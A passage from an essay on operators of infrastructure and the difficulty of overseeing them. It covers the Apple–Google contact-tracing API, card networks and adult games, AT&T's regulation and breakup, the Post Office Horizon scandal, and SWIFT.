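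On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced an API of their own for contact tracing. Between them they made the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, so no national app could do without them. They attached conditions:

- Matching had to happen on the phone, and the app could not use location data.
- Only a public health authority, or a developer acting for one, could use the API. Apple's *Exposure Notification Addendum* and Google's *Exposure Notifications Service Additional Terms* generally allowed one app per country.
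- Users had to opt in. In Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), the firms also said that they would switch the system off, region by region, when it was no longer needed.

Health authorities still decided how long and how close a contact had to be to trigger a warning, and how users reported a positive test.

A government that rejected these terms could still build an app, but it had to use the ordinary Bluetooth functions. Apple limits what an app can do with Bluetooth when the app is not open on the screen, which saves battery and makes it harder for apps to track people. But a contact-tracing app has to work while the phone is locked. Apple lifted the limit only for apps that used the new API.

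### Britain changes course

In April, Gould told MPs that waiting for Apple and Google would slow the project "quite considerably", according to Digital Health's *NHSX differs with Apple and Google over contact-tracing app* (2020). NHSX tried its own app on the Isle of Wight in early May. But on 6 May it also began a second version that met the companies' conditions, and it tested the two versions against each other. *NHS COVID 19 App* (Gould and Bailie, 2020), a briefing for ministers dated 15 June, gave the results.

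| | NHSX's central app | Version using the Apple and Google API |
|---|---|---|
| **Contacts detected on Android phones** | 69% | 99% |
| **Contacts detected on iPhones** | 4% | 99% |
| **Distance** | Average error of about 0.5 metres, on simulated data | No estimate, only a score based on signal strength |
| **Duration** | Varied widely, often too short | More consistent, often too long |
| **Expected to be ready** | Early July | Mid-August |

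If half of all contacts involved an Android phone's record and half an iPhone's, the central app would have registered only about 37% of them. The Independent reported a public figure of 75% for Android phones. According to the briefing, the developers expected to gain about five percentage points by fixing a problem with Huawei phones, which may explain the difference.

The API usually checked for nearby phones every three minutes and rounded the length of a contact up to the next multiple of five, so it typically recorded meetings of 12 to 13 minutes as 15. British guidance at the time counted 15 minutes within two metres as close contact. Rounding could therefore give someone a reason to stay at home after a meeting too short to count as close contact, although no health official had decided that it should.

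Gould and Bailie judged neither version good enough to release. They recommended the API because repeated attempts to fix the iPhone problem had failed, while the two companies were willing to work on improving distance measurement, perhaps by building Britain's method into their own system. The government announced the switch on 18 June. The new app was released to the public in England and Wales on 24 September, about twelve weeks after the central version had once been expected.

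Officials described the same iPhone problem in two ways. The briefing blamed a flaw in how the app ran on Apple's system, which left iPhones sending their own numbers but not receiving anyone else's. This account treats Apple's system as fixed and leaves developers to cope with it. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the government said that Apple's iPhones made it difficult for the app to register other users, which treats the system as something Apple could have changed.

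### France refuses

France also wanted central matching. Its digital minister, Cédric O, publicly asked Apple in April 2020 to lift its Bluetooth limit, but Apple did not. Both houses of the French parliament approved the app, StopCovid, at the end of May, and it launched on 2 June without the new API. Three weeks later, about 1.9 million people had downloaded it, but it had warned only 14 of them. Few people had the app and infections were falling, so the low number does not show how much Apple's Bluetooth limit contributed. France relaunched the app in October as TousAntiCovid and kept central matching.

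France showed that a government could refuse the companies' terms and still run a national service, but only with a technical handicap that its parliament could not remove. Developers elsewhere reduced this handicap but did not eliminate it. By mid-June, according to Gould and Bailie, Australia reported that its central app performed at about 25–50% on iPhones. Germany, Ireland, Italy, Austria and Switzerland had by then launched or were developing apps that used the API.

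### Who should have decided?

Critics can say that Apple and Google settled a public health question that elected governments had answered differently. How much a health service should know about an epidemic, and how much privacy people should give up for it, are normal subjects for legislation. The companies consulted governments before announcing the API, but they did not open the choice between central and on-device matching to negotiation.

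Contract terms limited later decisions as well. In April 2021 the British government wanted the app to ask people who tested positive to upload a list of the venues where they had checked in. Apple and Google blocked the update because it broke their ban on collecting location data. The ban did not apply to Scotland's separate venue check-in app because that app did not need the API.

The firms' defenders can argue that they protected people better than the governments would have. Police anywhere may be tempted to use a central record of who met whom. Singapore's government promised to use data from its central system only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. When contacts are matched on people's phones, there is no central record for the police to request. The app was still useful with this design. Gould cites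 research in Nature which found that digital contact tracing played an important role in reducing transmission.

Gould says that privacy came second to technical performance when Britain changed course. Ministers switched to on-device matching because the alternative detected only one in twenty-five contacts on iPhones, not because they were persuaded that on-device matching was better for the public. The result may well have been better for privacy, but the firms would have had the same power if they had preferred a design that exposed more data.

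### The card networks and adult games

Apple and Google published their conditions under their own names. In the card industry, a rule passes through so many companies that it can be hard to tell which one applied it.

When a customer buys a video game by card, the shop sends the payment to a processor such as Stripe or PayPal. The processor works with an acquiring bank, which collects the money for the shop through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network writes rules for the banks and can fine them for breaches. The banks pass the rules to the processors, which pass them to the shops. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 bans illegal transactions and also lawful ones that Mastercard, at its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand.

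In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Within days Valve removed many adult titles from Steam, the largest shop for computer games. It also told developers not to publish content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. About a week later itch.io, a shop popular with independent developers, removed all its adult games from its search and browsing pages. It gave developers no notice because, it said, it had to act quickly to keep taking payments.

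Each company could point to another one.

| Company | What it said about the removals |
|---|---|
| **Mastercard** | It had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and it allowed all lawful purchases |
| **Visa** | It processed legal purchases and did not moderate what shops sold |
| **Stripe** | Its banking partners did not let it support sexually explicit content |
| **Valve** | Its processors had cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, and Mastercard had not spoken to Valve directly although Valve had asked it to |
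| **itch.io** | It had to satisfy its payment processors |

These statements could all be true. Mastercard wrote a broad rule and may never have reviewed any of the games. A bank that could face a fine had reason to read the rule strictly, and the processor depended on the bank. The shop then had to guess which games would cause trouble.

A hypothetical example shows why shops tend to be cautious when they guess what a card network's rule forbids. A shop earns €100 million a year from card sales, including €1 million from adult games. If keeping those games carries more than a 1% chance of losing a year's card payments, the expected loss exceeds the €1 million the games bring in, so the shop is better off removing them all. It would make the same choice even if every game were lawful and no network ever intended to act. The vaguer the rule, the harder it is for the shop to rule out a 1% risk.

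Payment companies may reasonably refuse to earn fees from games that depict sexual violence, as some of these did. Checking thousands of independently made games for illegal material is also difficult, and a bank that gets it wrong may be liable. These reasons support removing particular games after somebody has examined them, but games that nobody had complained about also disappeared from itch.io's search results. The shop began listing free adult games again about a week later, since these involved no card payment.

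Developers could in principle sell elsewhere, but most other shops accept the same cards. Visa and Mastercard had shown how few alternatives this leaves when they stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, though in the developers' case they could say that they had not refused anyone.

US President Donald Trump issued the closest thing to a regulatory response on 7 August 2025, an executive order on "fair banking". He told banking regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to avoid lawful customers, and to look for financial firms that had turned such customers away for political reasons. The order arose from complaints by conservatives and the cryptocurrency industry and did not deal with games. It left Mastercard's brand rule in place because that rule is part of a private contract.

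### Telling a constraint from a choice

An operator can try to avoid an argument about policy by saying that the technology or the contract left it no alternative, and sometimes this is true. Winner checked by asking whether an arrangement follows from properties of the thing itself or whether somebody imposed it for their own purposes. Outsiders can turn this into three questions that they have some chance of answering.

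The first is whether another design was feasible. Weak distance estimates were largely an engineering constraint, because a phone in a back pocket sends a weaker signal than one on a table. The Bluetooth limit was mostly a choice. The same iPhones that registered 4% of contacts for one app registered 99% for another once Apple let that app run in the background, and an app can detect nearby phones the same way regardless of where the matching happens later. Apple had good reasons for the limit, but they concerned policy rather than engineering. Mastercard's brand rule is plainly a choice too, since a network could ban only illegal sales.

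Whom the operator consulted, and about what, also matters. Apple and Google talked to health authorities and accepted help with measuring distance, but anyone who wanted to use their system had to accept where matching took place. In the games case, Valve could not talk to the company whose rule its payment processors cited, and the developers were one step further removed from that company.

Finally, can the people affected appeal to somebody who can change the decision? A health ministry could ask Apple to reconsider, and Apple could refuse. A game developer could complain to itch.io, which would refer her to the payment processor, which would refer her to its bank. Schramm sees a general mismatch, because legal accountability deals with stated rules while operators often exercise power through how a system works. A judge can strike out a clause that goes too far, but she has no text to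 review when an operator leaves a function out of an API.

The first question is usually the hardest for an outsider to answer, because the operator has the evidence. Britain could answer it only because NHSX had built both versions of its app and compared them. A game developer cannot make that kind of comparison with a card network.

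## Why operators become hard to oversee

A regulator can demand evidence from an operator, whereas a game developer can only ask for it. But the operator's figures are of little use if the regulator cannot check them, and often the only people able to check them work for the operator.

Suppose parliament appoints an auditor to examine the firm that runs the pensions ministry's software. Almost everything she knows about the software comes from the firm's reports and engineers. When she asks to test it herself, the firm warns that tests on a live system could delay two million payments. No newspaper is interested in a database audit. Other officials handle data protection and the contract, and each can assume somebody else is watching. If she recommends a new provider, the ministry may take the firm's side because it needs the firm to produce next month's payment file.

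Nobody in this example is corrupt. All five obstacles appear in the history of the Bell System, the telephone network that American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran until 1984, even though a specialist federal regulator oversaw it for half a century. They also appear in the history of Horizon, an accounting system that the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office with almost no outside oversight.

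### One system under regulation

AT&T began in 1885 as a subsidiary of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. When Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Competing networks in the same town often did not connect, so a shop needed two telephones to take calls from all its customers.

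Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, proposed a single network under the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Universal service first meant that any telephone could reach any other, and only later that every household should have one. In return for the monopoly, Vail accepted public regulation. The bargain appealed to officials, who could control prices without managing competition, and to AT&T, which would no longer have to compete for customers.

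AT&T was meanwhile buying up its competitors, and in 1909 it gained control of Western Union. After the Justice Department threatened an antitrust case, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury settled the matter in a December 1913 letter to the attorney general. AT&T agreed to sell its Western Union shares, let independent companies use its long-distance lines, and stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval. The letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, spared the government a trial and let AT&T keep the rest of its holdings. AT&T could still buy companies that did not compete with it, and in 1921 Congress allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission, which mainly regulated railways, to exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law.

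The settlement left several bodies overseeing different parts of AT&T. State commissions set local rates, the Interstate Commerce Commission oversaw calls between states, and the Justice Department enforced antitrust law. A commission in Ohio could inspect the Ohio subsidiary's accounts but had difficulty judging what the subsidiary paid other parts of AT&T.

### What a telephone cost

The most important of those payments went to Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which made nearly all the equipment that Bell companies used. Regulators generally allowed a telephone company to earn enough revenue to cover its costs and a fair return on its investment:

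R = C + D + rK

R is the revenue allowed in a year, C is the running costs, and D is depreciation, the share of the equipment's purchase price charged to that year. K is the part of the equipment's value not yet written off, and r is the permitted rate of return.

Suppose a local Bell company buys a million telephones at $25 each when a fair price would be $20. The extra $5 million goes to Western Electric, which has the same owner. If the telephones last ten years and the permitted return is 7%, customers repay the $5 million through depreciation (D) and pay about another $1.9 million through the return on capital (rK). The local company's books are accurate, because it did pay $25 for each telephone. A regulator can detect the overcharge only by working out what Western Electric should have charged.

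Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 and ordered it the next year to investigate the telephone industry. The commission's staff could not judge Western Electric's prices in the usual way, by comparing them with what other sellers charged, because Western Electric had no competitor of any size for Bell's business. They had to work from the company's internal cost records, which it kept for its own purposes and understood better than they did.

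Commissioner Paul Walker, who led the inquiry, concluded in a 1938 draft report that Western Electric charged too much. He wanted the FCC to have power over dealings between AT&T's subsidiaries. AT&T attacked his methods, and the commission's final report in 1939 was much milder. The inquiry still had an effect later, because one of its lawyers, Holmes Baldridge, moved to the Justice Department and helped bring an antitrust case against AT&T in 1949.

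Some of Walker's conclusions may have been wrong. Bell companies argued that Western Electric's prices were lower than the few other manufacturers' prices, which could have been true, since Western Electric made far more telephones. But a low price can still be well above cost. Nobody outside the company could settle the argument, and outside evaluators of AI models now depend on developers in a similar way.

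### The cup on the mouthpiece

AT&T's published terms barred customers from using telephone attachments that the company had not supplied. The company said it could not take responsibility for the network if outsiders connected equipment to it.

The Hush-A-Phone was a plastic cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. It had no electrical parts. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 after telephone companies warned customers not to use it. The commission took seven years to decide, then sided with AT&T because it found that the cup made speech less clear and so harmed the telephone service. In 1956 a federal appeals court overturned the ruling. The judges pointed out that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that benefited them and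 did not harm the public.

Thomas Carter's Carterfone held a telephone handset in a cradle and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio, so someone on a remote oilfield or ranch could talk to a person on the telephone network. He sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T told customers that they were breaking its rules. Carter sued, and the court sent the question to the FCC. In 1968 the commission found that the Carterfone did no harm and that AT&T's ban had been unlawful from the beginning.

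AT&T replaced the ban with a rule that customers could connect other firms' equipment only through a protective device rented from the telephone company. The worry behind the rule was reasonable, because a faulty machine can put a dangerous voltage on a line and injure a repairer, or spoil a neighbour's calls. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences agreed that uncontrolled connections could do damage, but found that a programme of testing and certification could prevent it. The FCC introduced such a programme in the mid-1970s, requiring manufacturers to show that their equipment was safe and allowing customers to plug it into a standard socket.

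An overseer without her own engineers will find it hard to tell a real danger from one the operator claims for its own benefit, especially if the operator's warning is partly true. Everyone will blame her if she allows an attachment and the network fails, but if she forbids a harmless one, the loss falls on one small manufacturer and on customers who never hear of the product.

### The decree of 1956

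In the 1949 case, the Justice Department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, which would have created an independent supplier and a market price. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and to license all its existing patents to other American companies without charge.

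Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that free licensing of Bell's patents under the 1956 decree increased the number of inventions that built on them by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the gain. The published version estimates what would have happened without the decree by comparing Bell's patents with closely matched patents that belonged to others. If it had compared only the years before and after 1956, a general boom in electronics would have looked like an effect of the decree.

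The study counts later patents that cite the earlier ones over the next five years. This measure is imperfect because a citation does not prove that the earlier patent was useful, and many improvements are never patented. According to AcaWiki's summary of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, the gain came in fields outside telecommunications. This is what we would expect if newcomers could use Bell's patents for free but still could not sell telephone exchanges to Bell companies that bought from Western Electric. The decree gave others access to Bell's knowledge, but AT&T remained the main buyer and main producer of telephone equipment.

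### The Defense Department takes a side

The armed forces relied on AT&T's network, and their wish to keep it whole was one reason for the mild settlement of 1956. They again tried to prevent a breakup after the Justice Department brought a new case against AT&T in 1974. During the trial in 1981, Defense officials argued in a study that national security required the Bell System to remain a regulated monopoly. They added that the Justice Department did not understand how the network worked in an emergency. AT&T then offered the study to the court as evidence that the government itself opposed the case.

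Judge Harold Greene held a hearing on where the study had come from. His opinion, Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.*, gives an unusually detailed account of how an agency came to rely on the company it was writing about:

1. Lawyers at the Defense Communications Agency asked AT&T for help. AT&T's staff suggested ideas in at least three meetings and supplied a box of materials, including opinions on what various kinds of break-up would do.
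2. The lawyers sought out only one other private body, an association of smaller telephone companies that largely agreed with AT&T. They invited no company that favoured a break-up, though several others asked for meetings later and got them.
3. They let AT&T review the draft. No other private organisation had that opportunity.
4. They sent 43 of the 44 finished copies to government offices and the last one to AT&T. The Justice Department, which was suing AT&T, received its copy about a week later.

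The study depended almost entirely on AT&T for its technical content. Greene found that nobody at the agency seemed to have the skill to check it, and that senior officials made no serious effort to do so. The agency's general counsel testified that AT&T's help had made a federal agency knowledgeable about the network for the first time. By then the FCC had been regulating AT&T for 47 years. (The general counsel's own assistant testified that AT&T's briefings had taught him very little, so he may have overstated the point.)

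Greene believed that the Defense Department would have said the same without AT&T's papers, because it had opposed a break-up since at least 1956. He admitted the study as evidence but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one. He cleared AT&T of misconduct, since it had only answered a request, but criticised the department's officials for helping the government's opponent in a lawsuit.

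The department had the same kind of reason to defend AT&T's network as the European Central Bank had to defend the repo market. Greene wrote that without the technical detail AT&T contributed, the study was little more than a series of opinions. The department's worry was also reasonable, because one company with a single plan for the whole country can reroute calls after a disaster more easily than several companies that have to consult one another. In 1984 the government addressed this problem by setting up a centre where the separate companies' staff could coordinate in an emergency.

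Greene recorded in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1981) that AT&T also planned to call current and former FCC and Justice Department officials as its own witnesses. Responsibility for overseeing AT&T had been divided for decades, so the company could find an official who had approved of what another official was now attacking.

### The break-up

The US Department of Justice had a small team for such a large case. At one stage it had about 26 people working on it, eight of them lawyers, with a yearly budget of $1 million to $1.5 million. The evidence was also very dull. The Federal Judicial Center recounts that boxes of cost studies filled the corridor outside Greene's courtroom.

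Neither the dullness nor the Defense Department deterred Greene or William Baxter, who took over the Justice Department's antitrust division in 1981. According to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*, Baxter ended the existing negotiations at his first meeting with AT&T's lawyer and offered one set of terms. AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies but could keep its long-distance lines, its laboratories and Western Electric. Baxter reasoned that regulators should watch the part of the business that was still a natural monopoly, and that competition could discipline the rest.

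AT&T accepted the settlement in January 1982, partly because it feared that Congress would pass something worse. Income from long-distance calls had helped keep local rates low, so members of Congress worried that local bills would rise and drafted laws to change the agreement. AT&T ran a publicity campaign that stirred up enough protest to stop the legislation. Greene required ten changes and approved the settlement that August. On 1 January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional companies.

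AT&T lost power in the breakup. Long-distance calls became cheap and competitive, and in 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought what was left of AT&T and took over its name. Some observers had thought that AT&T had won. Frederic Withington, an executive at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, wondered "if AT&T lost any power at all", since it had kept the parts that seemed most valuable.

### What the monopoly delivered

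Bell's defenders can point to achievements in both service and research. The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 37% in 1940 to about 93% in 1980. Calls were reliable, and local service was cheap. Steady income from a protected business paid for Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and Claude Shannon founded information theory a year later. A company that had to beat its competitors every quarter might not have funded that work.

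The monopoly was not the only reason telephones spread. Americans also became much richer between 1940 and 1980, and independent companies served many rural areas. Telephones had spread fastest around 1900, when Bell had to compete. The research is a stronger argument for the monopoly, although the 17% increase after 1956 suggests that the public benefited more from that research once other firms could use the results.

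Oversight can succeed against an operator on which the state depends, but it can take decades. A court let AT&T's customers attach the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fit over the mouthpiece, and the FCC let them attach the Carterfone, which linked telephones to two-way radios. The Justice Department broke up AT&T, then the largest company in the world, over the Defense Department's objections. But the Justice Department had asked for the separation of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, in 1949, and the break-up came 35 years later on different terms. AT&T collected its revenue throughout, while firms that might have sold better telephones in the 1950s had gone into other businesses.

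### From a shortfall to a conviction

In Britain, self-employed postmasters run most post office branches under contract with the state-owned Post Office. From about September 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon in its branches to record sales and cash. ICL Pathway, a company in the Fujitsu group, supplied the system.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that Horizon could produce false figures. Bugs sometimes made a branch appear to have lost or gained money when nothing had happened to the cash. An error on a screen could turn into a criminal record in a series of ordinary steps:

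1. The postmaster counts the cash, and it is £2,000 less than Horizon's figure.
2. She calls the helpline, which cannot find a cause. Her contract makes her liable for losses, so she pays the difference out of her savings.
3. The next shortfall is larger, and she can't pay it. To open the branch for the next accounting period, she has to confirm figures that she knows do not match the cash.
4. Auditors from the Post Office arrive, find the gap and suspend her. The organisation's own investigators question her.
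5. The Post Office, which in England and Wales prosecuted such cases itself, charges her with theft and false accounting.
6. Her lawyer tells her that a theft conviction would probably mean prison, whereas a guilty plea to false accounting would probably not. She pleads guilty.

Because she pleaded guilty, no court examined the figures. Her plea also gave the Post Office one more conviction to cite as evidence that Horizon was sound. The Post Office could then ask a court to confiscate her money or sue her for the supposed loss, and some postmasters went bankrupt.

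The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so no independent official had to ask whether any money had really gone missing. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, independent public prosecutors brought the cases, but this was not a sufficient safeguard because they too relied on Horizon. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support.

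### A presumption in the computer's favour

English law made the figures hard to challenge. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces this presumption to the 1999 Act. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office supported the change.

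A defendant can rebut the presumption. Once she shows that the software may have gone wrong, the other side has to prove that it worked, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. But a postmaster could not inspect the software. Fujitsu kept the log of known errors and the full transaction records, and she had to request them from the organisation that was prosecuting her. If she did not know which fault had affected her branch, she could hardly say which documents she needed.

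The old rule also had drawbacks. It applied to every breath-test machine and cash register, and the person certifying that a computer was working properly might have no real idea whether it was. Researchers in the Probable Futures project call both rules outdated. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested from the start on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

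A system can be right almost all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their books every week, which makes 520,000 balances a year, and the software reports a false shortfall in one of every 2,000, or 260 a year. If dishonest postmasters cause 100 real shortfalls in the same year, 72% of the 360 shortfalls are false. The numbers in this example are invented and leave out honest mistakes at the counter, but the example shows why a witness can truthfully call a system reliable without helping a court decide whether one postmaster stole £2,000.

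### Who could change the accounts

A prosecutor who uses a branch's accounts against the postmaster has to assume that only people in the branch could have made the entries. The Post Office long insisted that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts, but it had to give up this position during a case brought by 555 postmasters, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser held in December 2019 that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the postmaster's knowledge.

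If an engineer can remotely add entries to a branch's accounts, an entry alone cannot prove what the postmaster did. Fujitsu's engineers needed some way to repair damaged records, as the support staff of any large system do. The finding does not mean that they caused most of the shortfalls, or that any of them stole money.

Fraser's judgment also discussed notes from a 2010 meeting at which Post Office and Fujitsu staff considered a bug that affected about 60 branches. According to the notes, widespread knowledge of the bug could cause branches to lose confidence in Horizon and might affect court cases in progress. AT&T had told outsiders that their devices would endanger the network, but the worry at the Post Office was about trust in the system.

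### What the inquiry has found so far

In the first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom had been convicted on Horizon evidence and that another 50 to 60 had been prosecuted but not convicted. Rowe gives the other common figure, more than 700 branch managers, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. That figure is probably lower because it covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

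Thousands more lost their branches or repaid money that had never gone missing, and about 10,000 people were eligible for redress in mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of each death but did not rule out a connection.

Williams found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could go wrong. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The second version, introduced in 2010, had the same kind of fault, and employees of both organisations knew it. Williams has promised to set out the evidence for these findings in later volumes. In July 2026, he said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the remaining five volumes were still some months away because he must first let the people he criticises respond.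 Rowe reports that the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them, and that prosecutors have not yet decided whether to charge anyone.

Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024. By October 2026 the government had settled 87% of the claims and the total paid had passed £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). Fujitsu (2025) has apologised for its part in the postmasters' suffering and says it is discussing a contribution with the government. More than two years after one of its executives told MPs that it had a moral obligation to contribute, the company had paid nothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*.

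### A regulated monopoly and a contractor

| | Bell System | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Who was responsible for oversight?** | The FCC, state commissions, the Justice Department and the courts | The Post Office as Fujitsu's customer, and ministers, who left it to run its own affairs |
| **Whose figures did they use?** | Western Electric's costs and AT&T's description of the network | Fujitsu's records and engineers |
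| **What was the argument against interference?** | Outside devices would damage the network | Publicity about bugs would damage confidence in the system |
| **Who in the state defended the operator?** | The Defense Department | The Post Office |
| **How did the public come to care?** | Telephone bills | A television drama in January 2024 |
| **How long did a remedy take?** | Eight years for the Hush-A-Phone, ten for the break-up case of 1974 | About 20 years from the first complaints to the 2019 judgment |

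The FCC never fully understood Western Electric's costs, and it got the Hush-A-Phone wrong, but a small manufacturer could still file a complaint with it, get a written decision with reasons, and show an appeals court where the reasoning was wrong. Postmasters had no such body. They complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but each dealt with the Post Office alone, and several were told that nobody else had the problem. To get a ruling on the software, hundreds of them had to find one another and sue together. The Post Office spent about £100 million defending that case, by Computer Weekly's count, and settled for £58 million, most of which went on the postmasters' legal fees, according to City AM.

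The two cases differ in more than the presence of a regulator. AT&T's later opponents included companies that could pay lawyers for years, and the customers it overcharged lost a few dollars a month. The postmasters were individuals who faced prison, and their convictions made them less likely to be believed.

Fujitsu wanted to keep its Horizon contract, and there is no sign that it wanted political power from the system. The Post Office used Horizon's records to exert power over postmasters, much as the American government used telegraph companies' copies of telegrams to watch the people who sent them. Fujitsu's figures gained official force when the Post Office relied on them to demand money and courts accepted them as proof.

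An older case suggests that outside checks on a system are not enough unless somebody with authority acts on what they find. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used accounting software called Capture. In 1997 solicitors for a subpostmaster, Patricia Owen, commissioned a report from a computing consultancy, which found several faults that users might not notice. Owen was still convicted of theft. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice, sent her case to the Court of Appeal only in October 2025 and has since referred two more, according to its *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC*.

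Britain has found it difficult to do without Fujitsu. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* reported that part of the contract to replace Fujitsu's Horizon software was still unsigned. Fujitsu also maintains the computer on which British police look up criminal records. When the latest maintenance contract ran out, the government sought alternatives and received no reply, so it gave Fujitsu another year for £9.5 million. Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* reports that the government published the award almost eight months later, after a journalist's request for information.

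## When a government gives the orders

A government that cannot replace an operator may still be able to command it. Operators have offices, staff and bank accounts, and the state where these are located can fine the firm or imprison its executives. One could therefore argue that infrastructural power belongs to whichever state has jurisdiction over the firm, and that the firm is only an instrument.

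Suppose the pensions ministry's cloud provider is based abroad, and its home government sanctions the pensions minister. The provider would rather keep the customer, but its executives could be prosecuted if they keep serving her, so they close the account. Under the narrow definition, a firm holds infrastructural power only if it has discretion over whether its system works. This provider has almost no discretion. The foreign government now has it, although that government owns none of the servers and has no contract with the ministry.

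### Hubs and the states that control them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, explains how states acquire this kind of power from networks that businesses built for their own purposes. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while connecting them all to one hub takes only 11,000. Network effects then keep the hub in place, because a bank gains little by leaving unless most of its partners leave too.

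Farrell and Newman argue that inequalities between countries persist, and that most of the important hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. Earlier scholars of globalisation, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected new hubs to appear and the inequalities to shrink.

A state can use a hub to collect information about the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Neither use is new. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies.

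To use a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that allow the state to give the necessary orders. European privacy laws, for example, limit the data that internet companies may keep, so European governments have less to collect. Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch internet traffic but could not readily order its technology companies to cut other countries off, because it had committed itself to keeping online business largely free of government control. Where several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together.

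### SWIFT

Banks founded SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, in 1973, partly because they did not want to rely on a messaging system that a competitor, the First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank), was developing. They made SWIFT a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT carries the messages in which one bank instructs another to pay, but it does not move the money itself. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

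A competition case made SWIFT even more central. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network. The decision protected institutions like La Poste from exclusion, but it also brought more of the world's payment messages to one place where a government could demand them.

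SWIFT presented itself as a neutral carrier. When the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for its records in 1992, SWIFT replied that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. It kept this position for the rest of the decade.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena SWIFT's records. SWIFT was a Belgian cooperative, but it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, within reach of American law. It complied in secret, and the Treasury used the data to trace terrorists' finances. Farrell and Newman treat this as an example of the panopticon effect. Bank customers learned of the programme only when the New York Times exposed it in June 2006.

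SWIFT then opened a data centre in Switzerland so that it no longer had to copy messages between European banks to Virginia. The Treasury now needed Europe's consent to get those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July. The Treasury now sends its requests to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that they are tied to terrorism and as narrow as possible. This gave the programme published rules and a reviewer, but Europol was an odd choice because European police also received leads from the data. According to Farrell and Newman, the dominant politicians in the EU were content with American surveillance as long as the United States shared what it found.

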